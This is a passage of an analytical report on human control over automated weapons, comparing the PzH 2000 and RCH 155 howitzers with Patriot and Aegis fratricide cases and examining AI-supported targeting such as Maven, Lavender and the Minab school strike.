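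The most important mechanical change is in loading the propelling charge, which a soldier does by hand in the PzH 2000. KNDS's product page, *RCH 155*, lists a fully automated loading system for both shells and modular charges. *The mission changes*, a page by ARTEC, the consortium behind the Boxer, lists navigation, fire control, laying and fuze setting as automatic too. The turret holds 30 shells. At ARTEC's maximum rate of nine rounds a minute, it could in theory fire them all in about three and a half minutes without anyone handling a shell or a charge.

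Neither KNDS nor ARTEC publicly explains who releases the shot. Presumably the commander or the other crew member does, from a console in the hull, but it is unclear whether one command releases a single round or a whole fire mission. When several shells must land together, the computer has to time the shots precisely, which leaves little time for a separate human decision before each one. An army that wants such a decision would have to ask for it and accept a slower burst.

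With nobody at the breech, a soldier can no longer end a burst by stopping work. The crew needs a command or a switch that interrupts the machinery, so its ability to stop a burst depends on how engineers designed the controls. The crew of the RCH 155 probably knows no more about the target than the crew of a PzH 2000, but it has less physical work to do and could pay more attention to the radio. Whether it does will depend partly on what else its two members have to watch, including the road, the vehicle and the sky.

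Even when the turret is empty, a commander can still approve or refuse the attack before the fire command. The empty turret therefore departs less from human target selection than the SMArt 155 shell does, although it looks more like a robot.

The two can be combined, since the RCH 155 can fire SMArt 155. In such a mission, people would choose the area, the type of target and the time. Machines would load and aim the gun, then select the vehicle. The crew would still have to let the gun fire, but nobody would have chosen the specific object that the slug hits.

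### When the crew leaves the vehicle too

KNDS's German product page, *RCH 155*, mentions autonomous driving and remote-controlled operation as future possibilities. No public demonstration of an RCH 155 firing remotely is known from 2025 or 2026. The tracked versions that KNDS presented in those years also have a crew of two. The German army's interest seems to be growing. In October 2026, hartpunkt's *Deutsches Heer zeigt offenbar Interesse an unbemannten Artilleriesystemen* reported that the army was apparently interested in uncrewed artillery and had selected several pilot units to test uncrewed systems for their own branches.

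An uncrewed howitzer would depend on its radio link in a way today's guns do not. If an enemy jams the link in the middle of a ten-round mission, the gun has to follow a rule somebody wrote beforehand. It can stop, which protects civilians if the situation has changed, or finish the mission, which protects the troops who asked for help. A crew on board can listen on another radio, look outside or at least notice that something is wrong with the vehicle. Boulanin and colleagues include deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms among the limits on a weapon, and a gun that stops when it loses contact would be a simple example.

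The greater danger is how a remote howitzer would fit into existing procedures. Some units use passive approval, under which a request for fire goes ahead unless headquarters objects. With a PzH 2000, a crew then still has to accept the fire command and load each round. If a remote howitzer accepted fire commands directly from the network, a busy headquarters could fail to object and the gun could fire ten shells without anyone after the observer having made a decision. Requiring a named officer to approve each mission would prevent this, and would add only a few seconds, which the automatic loader has already saved.

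## Has keeping a person at the trigger been enough in automated air defence?

Requiring an officer to approve each shot protects people only if the officer can tell a bad target from a good one. Air defence has the longest record of people approving shots at targets identified by a machine. Since the 1980s, its computers have classified approaching objects as well as aimed at them, and operators have had minutes or seconds to object. In several well-documented cases, people who could have stopped a mistaken shot did not.

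### A machine that labels the target

The American Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one and displays it as a symbol. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years' experience with such systems, much of it as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. He explains that Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

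| | PzH 2000 in indirect fire | Patriot in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what identifies the target | Usually an observer or staff officer | Software, from radar data |
| What the crew sees | Coordinates, ammunition, timing | A symbol for a type of aircraft or missile |
| What happens if the crew does nothing | The gun does not fire | The system fires |
| What the crew can do after launch | Nothing about that shell | Abort the missile in flight |

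Some short-range systems leave even less time. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, reports that in automatic mode the Goalkeeper naval gun, the Russian Pantsir and several others take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower airspace, which friendly jets and airliners also use. Hawley describes its software as "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army therefore originally instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

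That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because intercepting a ballistic missile happens too fast and is too complex for a person to direct every step. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the share below 9 per cent. The Army still came away confident in the automatic mode. It then reduced crews' training and the experience it expected of them.

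### The Tornado: a check that added little

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, reports that the Patriot screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards the battery. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path fitted the software's criteria for such a missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the threat known from Iraq.

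The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without a warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try the simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

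The missing IFF reply was not independent evidence that the software had labelled the Tornado correctly, because the software already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The crew needed a different kind of information, such as another unit's view of the airspace, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. Waiting would probably have helped too, since the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to engage early and trust the system.

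The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. It listed those rules among the contributory factors, along with the software's criteria, the training, the IFF failures and the planning of flight routes. The American investigation also found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

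The British summary does not state the firing mode. It says that the battery was operating "autonomously", but this means that it lacked links with headquarters. Bode and Watts say that the Army used Patriot in automatic mode in this war, while the summary says that the crew launched the missile, so it is unclear whether somebody ordered this shot or failed to stop it.

### The F/A-18: an order that meant more than intended

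After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a human check. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so someone could take a second look before the system fired. On 2 April, under this arrangement, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In Hawley's account, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

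The official account is different. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. The operators grew more confident as they heard one another's reports, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

The accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. Central Command says a person ordered an attack because of a false belief, while Hawley says a person ordered a preparation and the system's mode turned it into an attack. Hawley knows the system well and later worked on the Army's review of its human factors, but the public evidence does not settle which account is right. In both accounts the second look failed, and agreement between the two batteries was also a poor safeguard because both used the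 same kind of radar and software and could make the same mistake.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had followed their training, and Central Command decided against disciplining anyone. The Air Force then prohibited Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This restored human control, but approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. The new rule was never tested during the war because no more missiles came.

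### Why a good classifier can produce bad alarms

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, identified a mismatch between Patriot's procedures and the war it was fighting. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software recognised every real missile but mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile. The share of false alarms would be

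41 / (41 + 9) = 0.82.

An operator who believed every alarm would be wrong roughly four times out of five, even though the software had classified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly. In a mass missile attack with few aircraft in the air, the same software would give mostly correct alarms. How much operators should trust a classifier therefore depends on what else is in the sky, and they may know less about that than about their own equipment.

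The actual error rate was much lower than in this example, at two shootings in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But those two shootings were among Patriot's 11 engagements. The Board wrote that largely automatic procedures and trust in the software would suit heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more control in more crowded skies. Ding (2024) points to an earlier problem, a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who developed the software, but does not deny that human error played a part.

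### When the people are wrong and the data are right

In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending. Bode and Watts suggest that the confusion probably arose because Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and the old number now belonged to a navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number could have read the wrong aircraft's altitude.

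The captain of the Vincennes had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data, but its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. Telling operators to be more sceptical would not have prevented both kinds of accident, because the Patriot crews trusted a wrong label while the Vincennes crew disregarded correct data. Operators need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, and they need time to check whether it is.

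The problem has persisted through several generations of equipment. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Both airmen ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The sailors on watch did not know that the ship's IFF system had failed.

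Navy investigators still held the captain responsible because the decision was wrong given all the information available. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also mentions too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning the crew did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose aircraft it was protecting.

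### Lohatla: a shot at people nobody had targeted

In October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of position while firing and hit soldiers near the other guns. Nine died and 14 were injured. A computerised fire-control system could aim the gun, and early press reports speculated about a software fault. An army spokesman described a jam followed by uncontrolled fire. In early 2008, the defence ministry announced that its inquiry had found a mechanical cause, a broken pin that had let the gun turn beyond its safe limits.

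The cause matters for deciding who was to blame, and if the ministry was right, the accident is poor evidence about software. But on both accounts, the gun fired at people nobody had chosen as a target. A gun with a powered mount and an automatic ammunition supply can do this without any software that selects targets.

If the drives of a PzH 2000 failed in the same way, hand-loading would limit the damage to what the round already in the barrel could do. The crew of an RCH 155 would instead depend on interlocks that stop the gun from firing outside a safe arc.

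### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that each software upgrade in air defence took over a little more of the operator's work, until the operator mainly supervised a process too fast and complex to supervise properly. Armies then treated this arrangement as normal. Bode and Watts believe this has set an unspoken standard for human control without open debate, and that the standard is lower than the one diplomats are trying to write into law.

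They set out three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's output. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three, because their training had not covered false alarms, they lacked a wider view of the airspace, and they had little time or independent information to challenge the system's label for the aircraft.

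Since the 1980s, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force, but has never defined the phrase. Hawley writes that developers and users consider the requirement met even if it means little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

One reply is that these weapons do a job that people cannot do unaided, in settings that limit the danger. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that automatic modes exist for air and missile raids that would overwhelm human operators. Crews can quickly return Patriot and Aegis to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby. CNAS adds that better automation might have prevented the Vincennes disaster by helping an overloaded crew combine its data. Hawley, despite his criticism,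 agrees that a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation.

In 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles killed anyone or caused any damage. No one can say how many people would otherwise have died, but coalition troops were clearly safer with Patriot than without it.

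The argument about restricted settings depends on how armies use the weapons. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting explained that C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and that its computer uses them to work out where it may fire. Its shells destroy themselves if they miss. The Patriot battery that hit the Tornado had much poorer information about its surroundings, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Another speaker said that Israel's Iron Dome intercepts almost 90 per cent of its targets but has sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats, so even a system with a high success rate needs information about the aircraft around it.

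Bode and Watts show convincingly that a person with a veto may have very little control. Their evidence that the standard for human control has fallen is weaker, because they studied accidents in detail, and inquiries seldom examine cases where operators correctly stop an engagement. The official standard also rose at first after the 2003 shootings, when the Air Force took over the authority to fire and the Army began teaching crews to question the system's labels. But Hawley reports that training did not become much longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, so the crews' ability to meet the higher standard improved much less.

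### What experiments add

Accidents show that operators sometimes trust a machine too much, but they do not show how common this is. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Experiments on it can compare people who receive different advice on the same task.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), one of the largest studies of automation bias. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting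 without making them better at spotting errors. However, the participants were members of the public and were not under fire.

In another experiment from 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to tell enemies from civilians in simulated drone images. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed most of their decisions, including decisions to kill, and their accuracy fell substantially.

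A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues suggests that professional training does not stop people from being misled by a machine's errors. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course on using AI, diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. The trial was small and diagnosis is a different task from air defence, but the doctors had far more time than a Patriot crew.

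### What applies to a howitzer crew

The crew of a PzH 2000 does not receive an automated identification of the target, so the experiments do not describe its situation directly. The crew also has less reason to hurry for its own safety. The Patriot operators believed that a missile was about to hit them, whereas a howitzer crew that waits a minute for an answer mostly puts other soldiers at risk. And because the crew has to load every round, it does not spend long hours watching a screen, which Hawley thinks people do badly.

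The lesson about independent evidence applies to artillery too, chiefly to the people who approve the fire. An officer who rereads the observer's report before approving a mission checks about as much as the Patriot crew did when it sent its IFF query. A drone image or a call to another unit could reveal a mistake that rereading the report would miss. Under passive approval, silence also counts as consent, as it does in Patriot's automatic mode, and a busy staff is no better able to use its veto than a missile crew.

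The mistake behind the F/A-18 shooting could recur with guns more automated than the PzH 2000. After an order to make a PzH 2000 ready, a soldier must still load a charge before it can fire. On a remotely operated howitzer, the same order might fire the gun if the officer has forgotten which mode it is in. Designers could prevent this by using separate commands for "prepare" and "fire", each with the same meaning in every mode.

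Artillery already gets some targets from machines. Radar, for example, can work out an enemy gun's position by tracking its shells, but somebody still has to find out what else is there. If software also judges what is at the position and gives the officer a label, the officer's task is much closer to the Patriot operator's.

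## Where does the comparison fail when AI proposes the target?

The PzH 2000's fire-control computer calculates how to hit a given point. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve, so it helps an army decide what to hit. An army can check a ballistic calculation against physics and where the shell lands, but it usually has no equally good way to check a recommended target. Decision support can still look like a continuation of fire control, because in both cases a machine works quickly and a person authorises the attack.

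### Two kinds of answer

| | Ballistic calculation | Target recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Position, weather, charge and shell speed, mostly from instruments | Images, intercepted messages, reports and old records of mixed quality |
| Known right answer | Yes, within the gun's normal spread | Often disputed, and it can change from day to day |
| Repeatability | The same data give the same angles | New data or a new model can change the result |
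| Measuring error before firing | Test firings on a range | Trials on past cases, if these resemble the war |
| Measuring error after firing | Distance from the crater to the coordinates | Somebody has to find out who or what was there |
| The operator's ability to check | A second computer can repeat the calculation | Needs information that the software did not use |

The biggest difference is that a building's status as a military objective can change while its coordinates stay the same, because it depends on who uses the building and for what. The correct elevation for a given gun, shell, target position and weather, by contrast, will still be correct next year. A record of a building's use that was accurate when an analyst wrote it may be badly wrong ten years later, even if the software retrieves it perfectly.

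Repeatability is weaker too, partly because the software changes. The Pentagon's main targeting platform is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Until 2026 it included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others, and that users who build applications pick the model themselves. Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had no operational impact. An artillery school would test a new ballistic computer with live fire before accepting such a statement. The equivalent for Maven would be to run the old and new models on the same past cases and compare the results, but no such comparison is public.

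Measuring errors after an attack is harder still. Damage assessments tend to record whether the weapon hit and what it destroyed, so they can miss a wrong target, just as the gun's own instruments do. There is even less evidence about targets the software failed to recommend, because nobody goes to look at them. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that nobody checking the answer afterwards is a bigger risk than whether a human or a machine decides.

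Some tasks for AI do have a right answer that engineers can test, such as whether a picture contains a tank. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps showing that its soldiers identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, which fell below 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are old for this technology, and current software may be much better, but they show that an army can measure recognition. Measuring whether software is right that fighters are using a particular house is much harder, because the staff who check its answers may rely on the same intelligence.

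### The same fire command on the screen

If an army connected software that proposes targets to the PzH 2000, the gun commander would probably not notice. The fire command would look the same whether an observer had found the position with binoculars or a tired officer had accepted one that an algorithm marked in a drone image.

If AI proposed the targets, the howitzer would still count as semi-autonomous because a person would formally select each one, and the army could truthfully report that the gun had worked without fault. But the crew would have less reason to trust the command if nobody further up the chain had thought about the target, and they couldn't tell from inside the turret whether anyone had.

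An army could add a line to the fire command stating whether an algorithm or an observer proposed the target and when the target was last seen. A crew could do little with the first fact, but a gun commander who reads that nobody has seen the target for 26 hours has a reason to radio for confirmation. The line would help the approving officer more, because a symbol on a digital map looks the same whether it is based on three independent sources or one old database entry.

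### Which armies connect AI to their artillery?

Ukraine has probably gone furthest in using AI to propose targets. Its Delta system gives units a shared digital map, and software called Avengers marks enemy vehicles in video from drones and cameras. The defence ministry said in 2025 that Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, or one every 50 seconds. Commanders still give the order to fire. Some coordinates sent to Ukraine's PzH 2000s may have started with an Avengers detection, though nobody has documented a case.

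Britain's Strategic Defence Review (2025) promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The British Army took a prototype of this kind, ASGARD, to an exercise in Estonia in May 2025. In September 2025, the US 4th Infantry Division began firing howitzers through a new command network whose suppliers include Anduril and Palantir. The following month, Reuters reported that an internal US Army memo had rated an early version of the network "very high risk" because the Army could not control what users saw or monitor what they did. Army officials said they had since dealt with the problems. In a targeting network, such a gap could also make it impossible to establish later who had approved what.

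NATO has also adopted Maven, but the German armed forces do not use it, according to *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026). Poland signed a contract for it on 27 November 2026. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) puts the price at about $300 million for five years and says the system is meant to generate "possible action options" for commanders. No public source shows an AI system recommending targets to German PzH 2000s, although Germany's ADLER network has offered some decision support since its second version.

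Officials in all these countries say that people decide on attacks, but they rarely say who approves a recommended target, what that person sees, or how long the review takes. Those details determine whether the approval is more like an artillery commander judging an observer's report or the Patriot operator glancing at a symbol.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The largest known test of AI-supported targeting began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to O'Connor, they used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) explains that staff use the platform to plan a strike in a single program, which can suggest targets, help rank them, and work out the munitions and fuel. A language model scans and summarises documents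 for them. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports senior officials as saying that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons.

On the first day, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of directing an attack against a civilian object.

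The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. According to Air Force Times, satellite images that Amnesty International analysed show that a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. The American record did not reflect these changes, and *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) treats that failure as the basic problem. The description of the Minab site was about a decade out of date, while the sightings the Dutch staff had relied on at Chora were hours old.

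At least two chances to correct it were missed. According to the Los Angeles Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note, but the people who chose the targets never saw it, partly because their computer systems did not exchange data. Three sources also told CNN that the targeting software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts.

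### Was the software to blame?

The first explanations in March mostly did not blame the software. Albergotti's sources, who were former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the analysts who had built the target lists over many years. The New York Times reported, in an article that the Oman Observer ran as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, that investigators had examined whether AI models were at fault and that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

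In September, Bloomberg gave a less favourable account, based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack. Some staff at US Central Command trusted these recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions that had reduced their role.

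Palantir denies that its software chose the targets. In the October interview, Sankar said that people "jump immediately to something like AI picking the targets" and that this was not happening. Outlook India reported in September that the company saw no evidence that its software was at fault. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but that is his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

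These accounts conflict less than they appear to in headlines, because they concern different steps. Analysts probably caused the original error by leaving an old label in the records. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven then turned the label into a recommendation, and people approved it. It is therefore misleading to say that AI mistook a school for a base, since the mistake was already in the data, but it is too generous to say that AI had no part in the strike. A headline such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes beyond the evidence, because the review it describes is unpublished and reportedly found several causes.

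Nobody outside the inquiry can say whether the school would have survived without Maven. Albergotti's sources thought the base had probably been on an American target list for years, so a staff working more slowly from paper files might have attacked it too. But that staff would have had fewer targets to prepare each day, and perhaps more time to check when someone had last reviewed this one.

The public still has no official answer. According to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official later said the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed further examination. In July, the Associated Press reconstruction *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) noted that the military had evidence almost immediately. IBTimes UK reports that American personnel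 knew within hours that they had hit a school. In October, Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman, asked when the findings would be published. Bloomberg then reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the 3 November elections. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

Errors in choosing a target are harder to learn from than errors in aim. When a shell lands 600 metres short, the battery can correct its aim within a minute. By the time investigators finished their first report on Minab, American and Israeli forces had struck at least 12,000 more targets.

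### How long can a reviewer look at each target?

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds on average. This is the rate of attacks, and nobody has published the time that reviewers actually spent. If *k* teams work in parallel and share *N* targets over a period *T*, the time available for each target is

*t* = *kT* / *N*.

The table assumes that one team reviews each target once, that the reviews all take place within the 24 hours, and that the teams never pause.

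| Teams working in parallel | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes 12 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes 24 seconds |
| 20 | 28 minutes 48 seconds |
| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes |

Reviewing every target for an hour would require 42 teams on duty at all times, or about 125 in total with eight-hour shifts. A large military could staff that, so a high rate of attacks does not by itself prove that the review was superficial. Many of the Iranian targets came from existing lists. Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spreading the work over 48 hours doubles all the times in the table.

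Sankar's own figures suggest that the software has mostly reduced the number of people involved. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming ten working days of eight hours, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, or four hours for each strike. The new one takes

4 × 3,600 / 1,000 = 14.4 seconds.

Planning is different from approval, and much of the time saved may come from chores such as copying coordinates and matching aircraft to targets. These chores aren't worth keeping for their own sake, but staff who spent an afternoon on a target folder had some chance of noticing that a supposed barracks had a playground. Faster planning can remove that pause without anyone deciding to. Artillery lost a similar pause when observers stopped using trial rounds.

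Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the recommendations they receive, but he did not say how long it was. An army that wanted to refute him could publish the median review time and the share of recommendations that reviewers rejected, neither of which would reveal a target.

### Lavender and the errors that remain

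The best-known claims about error rates come from an earlier war. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in the Israeli magazine +972, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army allowed wide use of the list after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names early in the war and found about 90 per cent correct. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

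The Israeli army denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether somebody was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently under the army's rules and international law. Without records of individual decisions, outsiders can't settle what the software did or how carefully people checked it. The sources who contradicted the army were anonymous, but they gave detailed accounts, and several described the same short checks.

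Even the sample, if it took place as reported, tested only whether intelligence staff judged a man to be connected to Hamas. It could not show whether he was a lawful target, whether he was at home, or who else lived there.

Suppose that software proposes *N* targets, that a share *e* of them is wrong and that reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones. The number of wrong targets that remain is

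*W* = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

With 1,000 targets, the 10 per cent error rate that Abraham's sources gave for Lavender, and reviewers who catch half,

*W* = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 50.

If the reviewers reject none of the correct targets, the army attacks 950 targets, and about one in 19 is wrong. All these inputs are assumptions. No error rate for Maven in Iran is public, and an error rate for people in Gaza may differ greatly from the rate for buildings in Iran.

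| Assumed share of wrong proposals | Wrong among 1,000 | Left if reviewers catch half | Left if reviewers catch 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 per cent | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 per cent | 100 | 50 | 10 |

The total number of targets matters as much as accuracy. A staff that proposes 100 targets a day with a 10 per cent error rate, and catches half of the errors, would attack five wrong targets a day. With software that halved the error rate but proposed ten times as many targets, the staff would attack 25, if it still caught half of the errors. Each attack would be safer, but more civilians might die. A faster campaign might also save lives by ending a war sooner, but the war with Iran was still going on in late November.

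A second reviewer would halve the remaining errors again only if that reviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's. Two officers who read the same outdated label will probably both accept it. However many reviewers there are, they could miss nearly all errors like the one at Minab until someone checks a recent image or another source.

### What AI could do for civilians

Minab is part of a serious case for using AI in targeting. An internet search would have found the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that software comparing old and new satellite images could have detected the new wall and the separate entrance. Software can make such comparisons for thousands of sites every week, which people cannot do.

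His further conclusion, that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, is harder to accept. An AI-supported platform was in use that day and, according to Bloomberg, passed the error on. CNN's sources say it also warned that the intelligence was old. The staff may therefore have had at least some of the necessary technology, but not the time or the obligation to act on the warning.

This suggests using AI to look for reasons not to attack. Such a program would search recent images, maps, school registers and social media for signs of civilians near a target that people had already chosen. A false alarm would make an officer spend ten more minutes on a valid target, whereas a wrong recommendation to attack can kill a classroom of children. If the program did not draw on the database that produced the target, it would also provide the independent evidence that the Patriot crews lacked. However,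 an officer might take the absence of an alarm as proof that the area was empty.

There is little evidence that AI has reduced civilian deaths in war. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco's study for a research centre at Georgetown University, found that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people that worked during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is strong evidence of efficiency, but the comparison does not measure how often either group was right. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies do not supply them. He also warns that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up the old errors. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Palantir was emphasising civilian protection to appeal to a divided Washington. So far this is a sales argument,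 though it may lead to useful tools.

Better records are the most plausible benefit. Software could automatically store the kind of information that the Dutch state could not produce in court about the bombed compound near Chora, and record who dismissed a warning. But storing this information is not enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he did not know what role, if any, his company's model had played at Minab, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon has so far not released whatever its own logs contain.

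### Which lesson of the howitzer carries over

The PzH 2000 shows that an army can safely hand a machine a task whose result people can check. The same standard applies to AI. Comparing two satellite images or calculating flight times meets it fairly well, because a person can look at the images or repeat the calculation. Labelling a house as a headquarters meets it only if somebody can confirm the label from another source before the attack and find out afterwards whether it was true.

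The gun's long record of accurate aiming is not evidence that the software supplying its coordinates is reliable. Having a person approve the target in both cases does not solve this problem. Approval worked tolerably well in artillery when an observer had seen the target and the staff received a limited number of requests. Software may recommend a target that no observer has seen, and the recommendation can arrive with a thousand others.

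Armies know the highest rate at which a howitzer can fire without wearing out its barrel or exhausting its crew, and they plan around it. They could set a similar limit for target approval. If a proper review takes half an hour, 20 teams working around the clock can approve at most 960 targets a day. A commander who wants 1,000 would have to add reviewers or leave 40 targets for the next day.

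## How do existing and proposed rules treat a weapon like this?

An army could set a daily limit on target approvals, but none of the main rules on autonomous weapons, existing or proposed, would require it to. These rules mostly govern what a weapon does without a person, so they have little effect on a gun whose targets somebody has approved, however hastily. The PzH 2000 is a useful test of these rules because an army can use it in three ways. It can fire ordinary shells at targets people found, fire SMArt 155, or fire ordinary shells at targets software recommended, and the gun looks the same from outside in all three cases.

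### The American directive

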